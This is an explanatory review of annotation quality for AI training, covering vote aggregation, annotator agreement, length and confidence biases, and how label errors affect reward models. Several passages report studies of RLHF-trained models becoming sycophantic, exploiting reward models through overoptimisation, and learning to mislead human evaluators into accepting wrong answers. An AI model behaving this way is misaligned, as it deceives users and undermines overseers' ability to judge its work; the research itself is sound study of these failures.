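Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested 39 datasets with human labels and found that vote shares tend to understate the probability that a label is correct, while Dawid–Skene tends to overstate it. In a 7–3 vote among independent annotators who are each 70% accurate, the vote share is 0.70, but the probability that the majority is right is 0.97. Dawid–Skene corrects for this but overcorrects when annotators share errors, because it counts the same mistake as separate evidence each time. On the entailment data, the average gap between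 confidence and accuracy was 16.9 points for vote shares and 6.8 for Dawid–Skene.

A developer with some gold labels can reduce the problem. Singer and colleagues averaged the two sets of probabilities and rescaled the result using items with known answers. Across the 39 datasets, the gap for majority voting fell from 12.0 points to 8.5.

### More labels per item or more items

A budget for 3,000 labels can cover 3,000 items once or 1,000 items three times. Sheng and colleagues studied this choice by adding random errors to the labels of 12 existing datasets and training small classifiers on them. When new items cost nothing to obtain, the better choice depended on how accurate the labels were and how much data the classifier already had. On a mushroom dataset, relabelling helped more than adding items when there were 100 items with 60%-accurate labels, but adding items helped more when there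 were 50 items with 80%-accurate labels.

Relabelling is more attractive when items are expensive. If finding and preparing an item costs three times as much as labelling it once, an item with one label costs four units and an item with five labels costs eight. A budget of 4,000 units buys either 1,000 items with 60%-accurate labels or 500 items whose majority labels are 68% accurate. The 500 items with five labels each produced better classifiers on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

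Choosing which items to relabel helped further, but always choosing those with the most divided votes did not. When labels are 60% accurate, that rule still treats an item with 600 votes against 400 as divided, even though its label is practically certain. It also never relabels items with unanimous 3–0 votes, and 23% of those votes are wrong. The best rule chose items whose labels were uncertain based on both the votes and the classifier. With 60%-accurate labels, it gave an average accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when extra labels were spread evenly.

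Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators make correlated errors and find some items harder than others. Both facts weaken the case for relabelling.

In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) measured the value of extra votes on real labels, using three collections of dialogue in which three people had labelled the emotion. They predicted one person's label from none, one or both of the others' labels. The first vote reduced the average penalty (a negative logarithm, as in training) by 0.58, 0.58 and 0.18 in the three collections. The second reduced it by 0.22, 0.18 and 0.07, less than 40% as much in each collection.

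A simple way to save money is to collect two labels and pay for a third only when they differ. On a two-way question, this gives the same result as always collecting three, because a third vote can't outvote two that agree. If annotators are independent and 80% accurate, the first two differ on 32% of items, and the average falls from 3 labels per item to 2.32.

Test data should usually get more labels per item than training data, because a wrong test label marks a model's correct answer as an error. Hakimi and colleagues did this with their TikTok comments, using just over half of their labels on the test comments, which made up less than a quarter of the collection. Collecting three labels for every training comment instead of one would have taken 7,600 more labels, nearly doubling the total.

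## Judging the quality of preference comparisons

Every method of combining votes assumes that a correct label exists, but a preference comparison may not have one. An expert can confirm that Cyril Ramaphosa is South Africa's president, but can't look up which of two accurate explanations of his job is better. Developers have therefore often compared some of the answers themselves and treated their own choices as the gold standard.

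Comparisons also don't show the annotator's reasons. One summary of an article might leave out the main point, while another covers everything but gets a name wrong. An annotator who prefers the second may have missed the error or thought it unimportant, and the recorded choice is the same either way.

### Annotators who rewarded copying

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI project that had both problems. Annotators working for Scale AI chose the best of four summaries of a Reddit post or a news article. The researchers trained a reward model on 60,000 of these choices, then used it to train a language model.

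The language model learned to copy whole sentences from the original, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. For 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, annotators preferred its summaries to ones written by people. But they chose the first three sentences of the original over the model's summary 55% of the time for posts and 60% for articles.

Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 and 29 contained only statements supported by the original. For a model trained on human-written summaries, the figures were 8 and 19. The instructions were partly at fault, because they told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. But that doesn't explain why annotators preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some annotators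 checked mainly for copying because it was quick.

Hidden gold items didn't catch this. Scale AI used items that several trusted annotators had agreed on, so any shortcut those annotators shared would have become part of the gold answers. The items also came from the original model, so they became easier to recognise as the trained model's summaries changed. Because the project fed new choices into training almost at once, a poor annotator's work could influence the model before anyone noticed.

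The agreement figures contain a clearer warning. The project also had a simpler task, in which annotators chose the happiest of four continuations of a story:

| Who chose the same text out of four | Happiest continuation | Best summary of a Reddit post |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two annotators | 38% | 46% |
| An author of the paper and an annotator | 44% | 38% |
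| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

Suppose one of the four texts is the best and wrong choices are spread evenly over the other three. Two people who are each right with probability p then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)²/3. For summaries, this implies that the authors were right about 77% of the time and the annotators about 65%. If both groups were looking for the same thing, an author and an annotator would agree about 53% of the time (0.77 × 0.65 + 0.23 × 0.35/3), but they agreed only 38% of the time.

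The same calculation for the happiest continuation predicts 47%, close to the actual 44%. The annotators evidently understood "happy" much as the authors did, but had a different idea of a good summary. The figures are rough because they come from only 100 items per task. The paper's main text also gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and annotators, but its appendix, which the table follows, gives them as the agreement between pairs of annotators.

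### Closer supervision

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried again with much more contact between researchers and annotators. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements and based the instructions on what they learned. During paid training, annotators saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Annotators who were too slow or disagreed too often had to leave.

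Annotators also wrote down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities that they might not have noticed once they knew what the summary was supposed to say. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of one fixed model. If annotators began to prefer one source more often, their standards had probably shifted.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a similar approach for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test ranked answers to many kinds of request, from story writing to factual questions. A second group, who had not taken a screening test, judged answers only for evaluation.

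Bai and colleagues at Anthropic supervised annotators more lightly in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They selected crowd workers whose conversations with the model were well written and varied, but didn't check the workers' choices between answers. They largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with more checks.

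*HREF* (2024) recruited native English speakers on Prolific who had a degree and an approval rating above 99%. For *RMB* (2024), students compared answers after reading a list of features that a good answer to the request should have.

| Project | What people compared | Who agreed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two summaries | Annotator and researcher | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two summaries | Two researchers | 73% |
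| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to varied requests | Two screened annotators | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to varied requests | Two unscreened annotators | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Replies in open conversation | Crowd worker and researcher | about 63% |
| *HREF* | Answers on 11 types of task | One annotator and the others | 67.0% |
| *RMB* | Which answer is more helpful | Students | 70% |
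| *RMB* | Which answer is more harmless | Students | 86% |

Some pairs of answers are much harder to judge than others, so these figures don't show which annotators are better. In the summary project, agreement between annotators and researchers ranged from about 65%, when the weakest annotators compared two summaries by the same model, to about 85%, when the best annotators compared an easy pair. The researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. In *HREF*, agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the type of task.

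Agreement may also fall because the models have improved. Anthropic's final reward model correctly predicted crowd workers' choices in 74% of comparisons between answers from the earliest models, but in only 67% of those between answers from the latest. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign that good answers are harder to tell apart. If agreement drops during a project, a developer can give annotators some of the old pairs to check whether their work has got worse before faulting them.

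### What 73% agreement implies

Suppose one answer in each pair is truly better, and each annotator picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

which gives p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. If agreement is 73%, each annotator is right about 84% of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² is 0.73. Agreement of 63% implies an accuracy of about 75%, if both people are equally accurate.

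Results from the summary project allow a rough test of these assumptions. Annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time, which implies that each was right 83% of the time. A majority of three such annotators would be right 92% of the time. Single annotators also agreed with researchers 72% of the time on the comparisons that several people had judged, so the researchers' implied accuracy is 83% too. The majority should then agree with a researcher 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17, or about 78%, of the time, which is close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues found.

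Many of the disagreements must have been over pairs where most people leaned towards the same answer, because a majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with a researcher. Annotators would also agree 72% of the time if 44% of pairs had an obvious winner and they guessed at random on the rest (0.44 + 0.56/2 = 0.72). But then a majority vote wouldn't have raised agreement, since three random guesses predict a researcher's choice no better than one.

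The calculation counts shared mistakes as accuracy, such as when annotators and researchers both prefer longer summaries for no good reason. For the project's best-known figures, it also implies, strangely, that the annotators are better than the researchers at applying the researchers' own standard. Researchers who agree with one another 73% of the time would be right 84% of the time, while annotators who agree with them 77% of the time would be right about 90% of the time. The strange result probably arises because the 73% is imprecise, with a standard error of four points.

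Training data can be useful even when annotators don't agree closely with researchers. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the annotators who agreed less with the researchers, the reward model didn't improve. In Bai and colleagues' project, the largest reward model was trained on crowd workers' choices, but its choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the workers' did. This was probably because some of the workers' random errors cancelled out in training.

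### The same greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

Developers can also check whether annotators' judgments are consistent with their own earlier ones, which requires no gold standard. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used this approach to argue that many annotations don't reflect real preferences. They searched two existing datasets for cases where one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once.

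In PRISM, where people score models' answers up to 100, the researchers found 683 pairs of similar items rated by the same person. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. But 71 of the 136 had different answers or slightly different requests, and a person can reasonably give two answers different scores. Only 44 cases had the same request, the same answer and the same model.

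One person had said "Hello" to a model, which replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The person scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Someone else gave a correct explanation of whether a geocache can be buried 89 the first time and 15 the second. The researchers read all 44 cases and sorted them by probable cause:

| Probable cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | The greeting |
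| A preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | An answer that only repeated the question, scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled view | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

In all 44 cases, the scores were at least 15 points apart, so the cases illustrate large inconsistencies but don't show how often people are inconsistent. The causes are the researchers' interpretations, and nobody asked the person who scored "Hello" 10 on one day and 100 on another why the scores differed.

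In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were from 0 to 100. The researchers picked three pairs of requests they considered equivalent apart from wording. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since one version of the reactor request mentioned ignoring alarms and the other didn't. For a pair of harmless questions about executives' education, only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

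In the paper, removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, the researchers grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. The researchers then simulated small projects by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

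These results show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the removed annotators were wrong. Requests on one theme can differ greatly in severity. An annotator might rate three requests about animal cruelty 20, 60 and 100 because the first is mild and the last is appalling. By this measure, that annotator looks inconsistent, while one who rates the same requests 90, 95 and 100 looks consistent. Removing the first annotator would make the data stricter and possibly worse.

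Ghafouri and colleagues also consider whether annotators were not paying attention, but report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. They discuss whether more elaborate statistical models could account for the inconsistency, or whether it could average out in a large dataset. They doubt this because the inconsistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, but they accept that the effect on trained models is unknown.

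Repeating items is still a cheap way to check an annotator's consistency. The researchers suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% costs $250. They also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, so at the 5% rate an annotator has to label 300 to 400 items before the check is useful. Even 20 repeats give an imprecise estimate. If someone makes the same choice on 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their consistency is about 80% ± 18 points.

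Repeated comparisons are more informative when averaged over many annotators, especially alongside the rate at which annotators agree with each other. If annotators agree with each other 73% of the time and with their own earlier choices 75% of the time, most of the disagreement is random, and more votes will help. If they instead repeat their own choices 95% of the time, they have stable but different standards, and the developer should review the guidelines or accept that tastes differ.

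### When neither answer is better

An annotator who has to choose between two equally good greetings can only guess. A "no preference" option lets them record that neither is better. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that answers to opinion surveys change dramatically when people can say that they don't know.

Another option is to ask annotators whether each answer is acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20 people in Malaysia and 107 prompts on locally relevant topics. Three people judged three answers to each prompt and gave reasons. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. The paper gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A project that kept only the most popular answer would discard the other.

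The participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, each answer would have had a 72% chance of winning a majority, and two or more would have won one on about 80% of prompts, close to the observed 79%. The result therefore shows that people often accept more than one answer when the form allows it, but not that they agreed on which answers were valid. Their written reasons do suggest that some were.

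Developers disagree about what to do with weak preferences. Bai and colleagues let annotators indicate how strongly they preferred an answer and dropped comparisons with the weakest rating. Stiennon and colleagues used a nine-point confidence scale and found that low-confidence choices were less useful than the rest, but including them still made the reward model more accurate. It is safer to record the strength of each preference and test the effect of dropping the weak ones. Annotators who choose "no preference" unusually often may be doing so to avoid reading the answers, so it is worth including some pairs with an obvious winner as a check.

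### Length and confidence

Annotators often favour longer answers. In Stiennon and colleagues' summary project, they preferred the largest trained model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, but only about 65% after controlling for length. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over one trained only on human-written summaries.

The preference for longer summaries is only partly bias, because a longer summary can cover more of the post. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, with conciseness fifth, so annotators who preferred a fuller summary were arguably following the instructions. A developer who wants short answers has to tell annotators so, and can also have them compare answers of similar length.

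A confident tone is harder to justify as a quality. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues (2023) had models produce answers that varied in assertiveness, and annotators preferred the more assertive ones. The annotators' overall scores reflected many kinds of error but underweighted false statements and inconsistencies. The study also found preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes models more assertive.

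The usual remedy is to ask about each quality separately. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators rate some summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A summary with any statement that wasn't in the original post could score at most 5 for accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues added yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer made up facts or broke a constraint in the request. They stopped asking whether answers were "potentially harmful" because this required too much guessing about how people would use them. Instead, they asked about specific faults, such as insulting a protected group.

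Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking annotators to describe a problem with a summary. Two people may disagree about which problem is worst but still agree that both are real. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a related proposal to give annotators several written rules and collect a separate preference for each.

*BeaverTails* (2023) offers some evidence that more specific questions help, though it mostly concerns labels for single answers. Its researchers and 70 full-time annotators at first disagreed about what made an answer harmless, including whether an incorrect answer could count. After they replaced the overly simple criteria, agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%. Agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months, probably also because of practice and feedback.

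Tone still affects ratings when annotators answer separate questions. Hosking and colleagues found that assertiveness also influenced which errors people marked, so an annotator may rate a false answer as accurate because it sounds confident. A developer can measure this effect by rewriting some answers in a more confident tone, without changing the facts, and checking whether their accuracy ratings rise.

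### Agreement with the user

An answer can also win by telling users what they already think, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They labelled the answers with features such as "truthful" or "matches the user's beliefs", then used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of winning. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, and the two features conflict only when the user is wrong.

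Newer evidence makes the problem look more limited. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the gap varied between datasets. The largest gaps often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A dataset-wide average can therefore exaggerate the problem by counting deserved agreement as flattery, or hide it if annotators reward undeserved agreement only on certain topics.

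These results suggest a check that needs few extra labels. The developer can select comparisons in which the user says something false and count how often annotators chose the answer that agreed with the user. As a second check, other annotators can compare the same answers with the user's opinion removed from the request. If they choose the agreeing answer less often than the first annotators did, its advantage came from the opinion. Neither check will work if the annotators share the user's false belief.

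### Errors that annotators cannot find

Bai and colleagues told crowd workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred answers containing broken web links, which they could have noticed by clicking them.

The researchers also wrote a pair of answers to a question about American presidential elections. One was an apology for not knowing, with a suggestion to search the web. The other was a fluent explanation of the Electoral College with several wrong details, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win). The reward model scored the wrong explanation much higher. This was only one example, and the reward model had been trained on answers written by models, not people. Still, a reward model is unlikely to learn to penalise subtle errors if the annotators who supplied its data rarely noticed them.

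Training can make the problem worse, because it rewards errors that annotators miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Jiaxin Wen and others, tested this by giving people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. After training with human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for computer programs. Annotators could agree more during such training while becoming less accurate, if the errors become equally convincing to everyone.

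Annotators' limited time or knowledge may also explain some low agreement. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people on Prolific assessed 900 answers from AI assistants, and alpha between one person's score and the average of the others' scores was only 0.320. After reading some of the disputed cases, the researchers suspected that the annotators had known too little about the subject or spent too little time.

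Software can find some of these errors. A program can test every link or run code before an annotator sees the answer, and a search tool can help annotators check names and dates faster. None of these studies measured how much such tools improve comparisons. Search also has limits, as non-experts' results on the GPQA questions showed.

The developer needs specialists to catch errors like these, such as the physicians who saw differences in accuracy between medical answers that lay participants rated about equally. Specialists are too expensive to judge every pair, but they can help measure how much lay annotators miss. A specialist takes some correct answers and plants one realistic error in a copy of each. The developer then mixes these pairs into the ordinary work as hidden gold items, because the better answer is known, unlike in most comparisons. If annotators choose the correct version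 only 55% of the time, they are noticing about one error in ten and guessing on the rest, because 0.10 + 0.90/2 is 0.55.

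## Estimating what label errors do to the trained model

A developer who knows roughly how many labels are wrong still has to estimate how much the errors harm the model. Errors at the same rate can do little damage or reverse what the model learns, depending on whether they are random or systematic.

### How random flips shrink the reward gap

Suppose an annotator would prefer answer A to answer B with probability P, but records the wrong choice with probability ρ, whichever answer that favours. (Here ρ is an error rate, not a correlation.) The developer sees a vote for A in two cases. Either the annotator prefers A and records it correctly, which has probability (1 − ρ)P, or the annotator prefers B and slips, which has probability ρ(1 − P). The sum is

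observed share for A = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)P

If P is 0.9 and ρ is 0.2, the observed share is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores should be ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. The flipped labels reduce it to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05.

| True preference for A | True reward gap | Observed share with 20% flipped | Reward gap learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
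| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 |

A still scores higher in every row, and random flips can't reverse that order while ρ is below one half. But the flips shrink the score gap most when the preference is strong. However strongly people prefer A, its observed share can't exceed 0.8, so the gap can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. A reward model trained on these labels may therefore score a dangerous answer only a little lower than a clumsy one.

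Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive a formula that reverses the shrinkage. If g is the gap learned from the flipped labels and a is ρ/(1 − ρ), then

true gap = ln[(eᵍ − a) / (1 − a·eᵍ)]

With ρ = 0.2 and g = 1.05, this gives back 2.20. But the developer has to know ρ, because an observed share of 0.74 could also come from people who really divide 74 to 26 and make no mistakes. Wang and colleagues build the correction into the training penalty and choose the assumed error rate by trial. They also assume that one answer in each pair is always the truly preferred one, which is reasonable for questions of fact but not for questions of taste. If the developer sets the error rate at 40%, the method treats a real 60–40 difference of opinion as unanimous preference plus errors.

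Label flips also reduce how much information each comparison provides. To recover P, the developer subtracts ρ from the observed share and divides by 1 − 2ρ, which magnifies the sampling error by 1/(1 − 2ρ). Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the same precision requires 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many comparisons. That factor is about 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 6 at 30%, rising to 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

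These factors apply when P is near one half. When P is 0.9, the flips also move the observed share towards one half, where sampling error is larger, so a 20% flip rate requires about six times as many comparisons as there would be without flips. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proved a bound of the same form for a simplified language model trained with a corrected version of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their bound on the error is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ρ) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons.

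### Why more data cannot remove a lean

Suppose the errors all favour longer answers. On 20% of comparisons, the annotator picks the longer answer without reading either. On the rest, 60% of annotators prefer the shorter answer, which is the better one. The shorter answer then gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the labels, so most labels favour the worse answer. If 20% of the labels had been flipped at random instead, the shorter answer would still have had a majority, with 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

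Collecting more comparisons makes this worse. The shorter answer gets a majority by luck in about three in ten samples of 100 comparisons, but practically never in samples of 10,000, because the estimate gets closer to 0.48 as the sample grows.

The learned gap is tiny, only ln(0.52/0.48) or 0.08 in favour of the longer answer, but reinforcement learning can enlarge its effect. Training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model has a known ideal result, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the total to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the starting model gives the long and the short answer equally often, the long one's share becomes:

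| Strength of optimisation (β) | Share of long answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 50 | 98% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for answers that agree with a user's false belief. They assume unlimited comparisons, so a shortage of data can't cause the bias in their model. Whether the reward favours agreement depends on the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one, averaged across pairs, not on how many pairs the agreeing answer wins. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on nine pairs and 1% of the time on a tenth, where agreeing would be absurd. The log-odds are about 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and the reward favours correction.

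The researchers also tested the amplification on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting them, and the researchers scored these with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then generated N new answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and rarer on the others, so optimisation strengthens good tendencies as well as bad ones. The experiment didn't trace the scores back to particular annotators, so it is better evidence that optimisation amplifies these tendencies than of where they come from.

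Even a reward model without systematic bias has random errors, and hard optimisation exploits them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) showed this by using one reward model in place of human judges and training others to imitate it. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, the quality of its answers first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Ten times as many comparisons raise log M by only 2.3, so they justify at most about that much extra divergence. This result covers only random errors, and extra comparisons do not justify more divergence when the labels are systematically biased.

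### Preference labels flipped on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of label errors by reversing some of a dataset's labels and training on the result. Wang and colleagues did this with conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness data and with summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-5 compared the resulting answers with those of the same model before preference training, so a score of 50% means no improvement. In the rows marked "reward model", the reward model chose the best of 20 answers.

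| Model | Data | Method | No flips added | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Conversations | Reward model | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Conversations | DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Summaries | Reward model | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Summaries | DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | Conversations | Reward model | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
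| Qwen-3-1.7B | Conversations | DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | Summaries | Reward model | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | Summaries | DPO | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

Flipping the first 20% of labels lowered performance by an average of six points, and flipping the next 20% lowered it by another ten. The real error rates were higher than the column headings because the original labels already contained errors. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% at random would correct some and spoil others, leaving 35% wrong. Flipping 40% would leave 45% wrong, and the labels would then carry almost no information.

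The corrected penalty helped considerably. With 40% of the conversation labels flipped, Llama trained with the corrected form of DPO scored 85.6%, about the same as ordinary DPO without added flips. Ordinary training gives most weight to the comparisons that the model gets most badly wrong, many of which are mislabelled. The corrected penalty gives these comparisons very little weight. However, it would also give little weight to a correct label when the model is confidently wrong.

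Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found the same acceleration in an older and smaller model, T5-Large. They used a larger model to supply the correct preferences, so they could set the error rate exactly, from 5% to 50%. Another ten points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped somewhat at 45% error and was harmful at 50%, where the labels were random. The steep fall fits the formula, because raising the error rate from 40% to 45% quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

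In one study, three kinds of label error did similar harm at the same rate. None of the three favoured any type of answer, so the result doesn't extend to systematic errors. The study's often-quoted estimate that 20% to 40% of real preference labels are wrong can overstate the annotators' own error rate, because it is based on how often labels disagree with some reference, and references contain errors too.

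*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compares the effects of random and systematic label flips. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's comparisons with DPO and measured how often it ranked the preferred answer first in test pairs. With the original labels, it did so 63.3% of the time. Flipping 20% of the labels at random reduced this only to 62.9%, but flipping the same share based on answer length, to create a bias towards shorter answers, reduced it to 54.3%. Guessing scores 50%, so the systematic flips removed about two-thirds of the model's gain over guessing, and the random flips about 3%. An existing method designed for noisy labels did worse than plain DPO on the length-based flips at rates of 20% and above.

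Random flips sometimes do more harm. In the same paper, Mistral-7B trained by a related method won 32.1% of comparisons on a standard test of instruction-following, after adjustment for length, but only 25.1% when 20% of its training labels were flipped at random. Ranking two answers requires only the right order, while writing better answers also depends on the size of the learned gaps between answers, which the flips shrink. That may explain part of the difference from the earlier result, though the models and data also differed.

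### Wrong demonstrations and wrong answer keys

As with soft labels, a model trained on demonstrations will, in the ideal case, reproduce the mix of answers in its training data. Suppose 20% of the labels on one kind of review are wrong at random. A program that always takes the model's most probable label would still make no mistakes on those reviews, but one that samples from the model's probabilities would be wrong 20% of the time.

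*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests how far real models come from this ideal. The researchers reversed the labels on positive and negative reviews, and replaced the answers to questions about a passage with answers to other questions. Reviews have an accuracy score, and questions have F1:

| Task | Model | All original | 20% corrupted | 30% corrupted | 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
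| Reviews | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Reviews | Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Reviews | Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions | Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions | Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |

Wrong answers did much more harm than typing errors in the input. When the researchers put typing errors into 40% of the reviews and passages, Qwen2 scored 94.2 and 69.6, practically the same as with clean text. A developer with limited checking time should therefore spend it on the answers. Some results in the table are odd. For example, Llama-2 did far better on questions with 40% of the answers corrupted than with 30%, and the extra corruption is very unlikely to have caused the improvement. A difference of a few points between single training runs is therefore weak evidence of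 a real effect.

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned a larger model, GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples in each of several fields. Performance in finance, health and law rose sharply as the share of correct examples went from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. The paper is less useful for realistic error rates, because its abstract calls the damage from 10% to 25% incorrect data dramatic, while its results section calls the effect insignificant. The researchers compared their results with GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so readers can't separate the loss caused by errors from the loss caused by fine-tuning itself. Two of the three authors work for a company that supplies training data.

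Errors also matter when a program grades the model's answers, because the program needs a correct answer key. Some earlier studies found that models improved at mathematics almost as much with an entirely wrong key as with a correct one. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the wrong key from one such study and removed 16.4% of the items because the "wrong" answers were, or might be, correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and others had the right answer in an unexpected format.

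After this cleaning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the wrong key was 9% less accurate on a standard mathematics test than when trained on the correct key. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong, and the drop grew steadily as that share rose. When half were wrong, none of five proposed improvements to the standard training method outperformed it.

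The wrong key consisted of mistakes the same model had made earlier. The model earned more reward when trained on this key than on the correct one, because it already tended to make those mistakes. The same could happen when annotators share a misconception with the model.

### Small careful datasets and large noisy ones

Under the formula for random flips, the information in a comparison is proportional to (1 − 2ρ)² near P = 0.5. This gives 0.81 for a careful annotator who is wrong 5% of the time and 0.16 for a hurried one who is wrong 30% of the time. One careful comparison is therefore worth about five hurried ones, and is the better buy if it costs less than about five times as much. This calculation does not apply if the hurried annotators share a bias.

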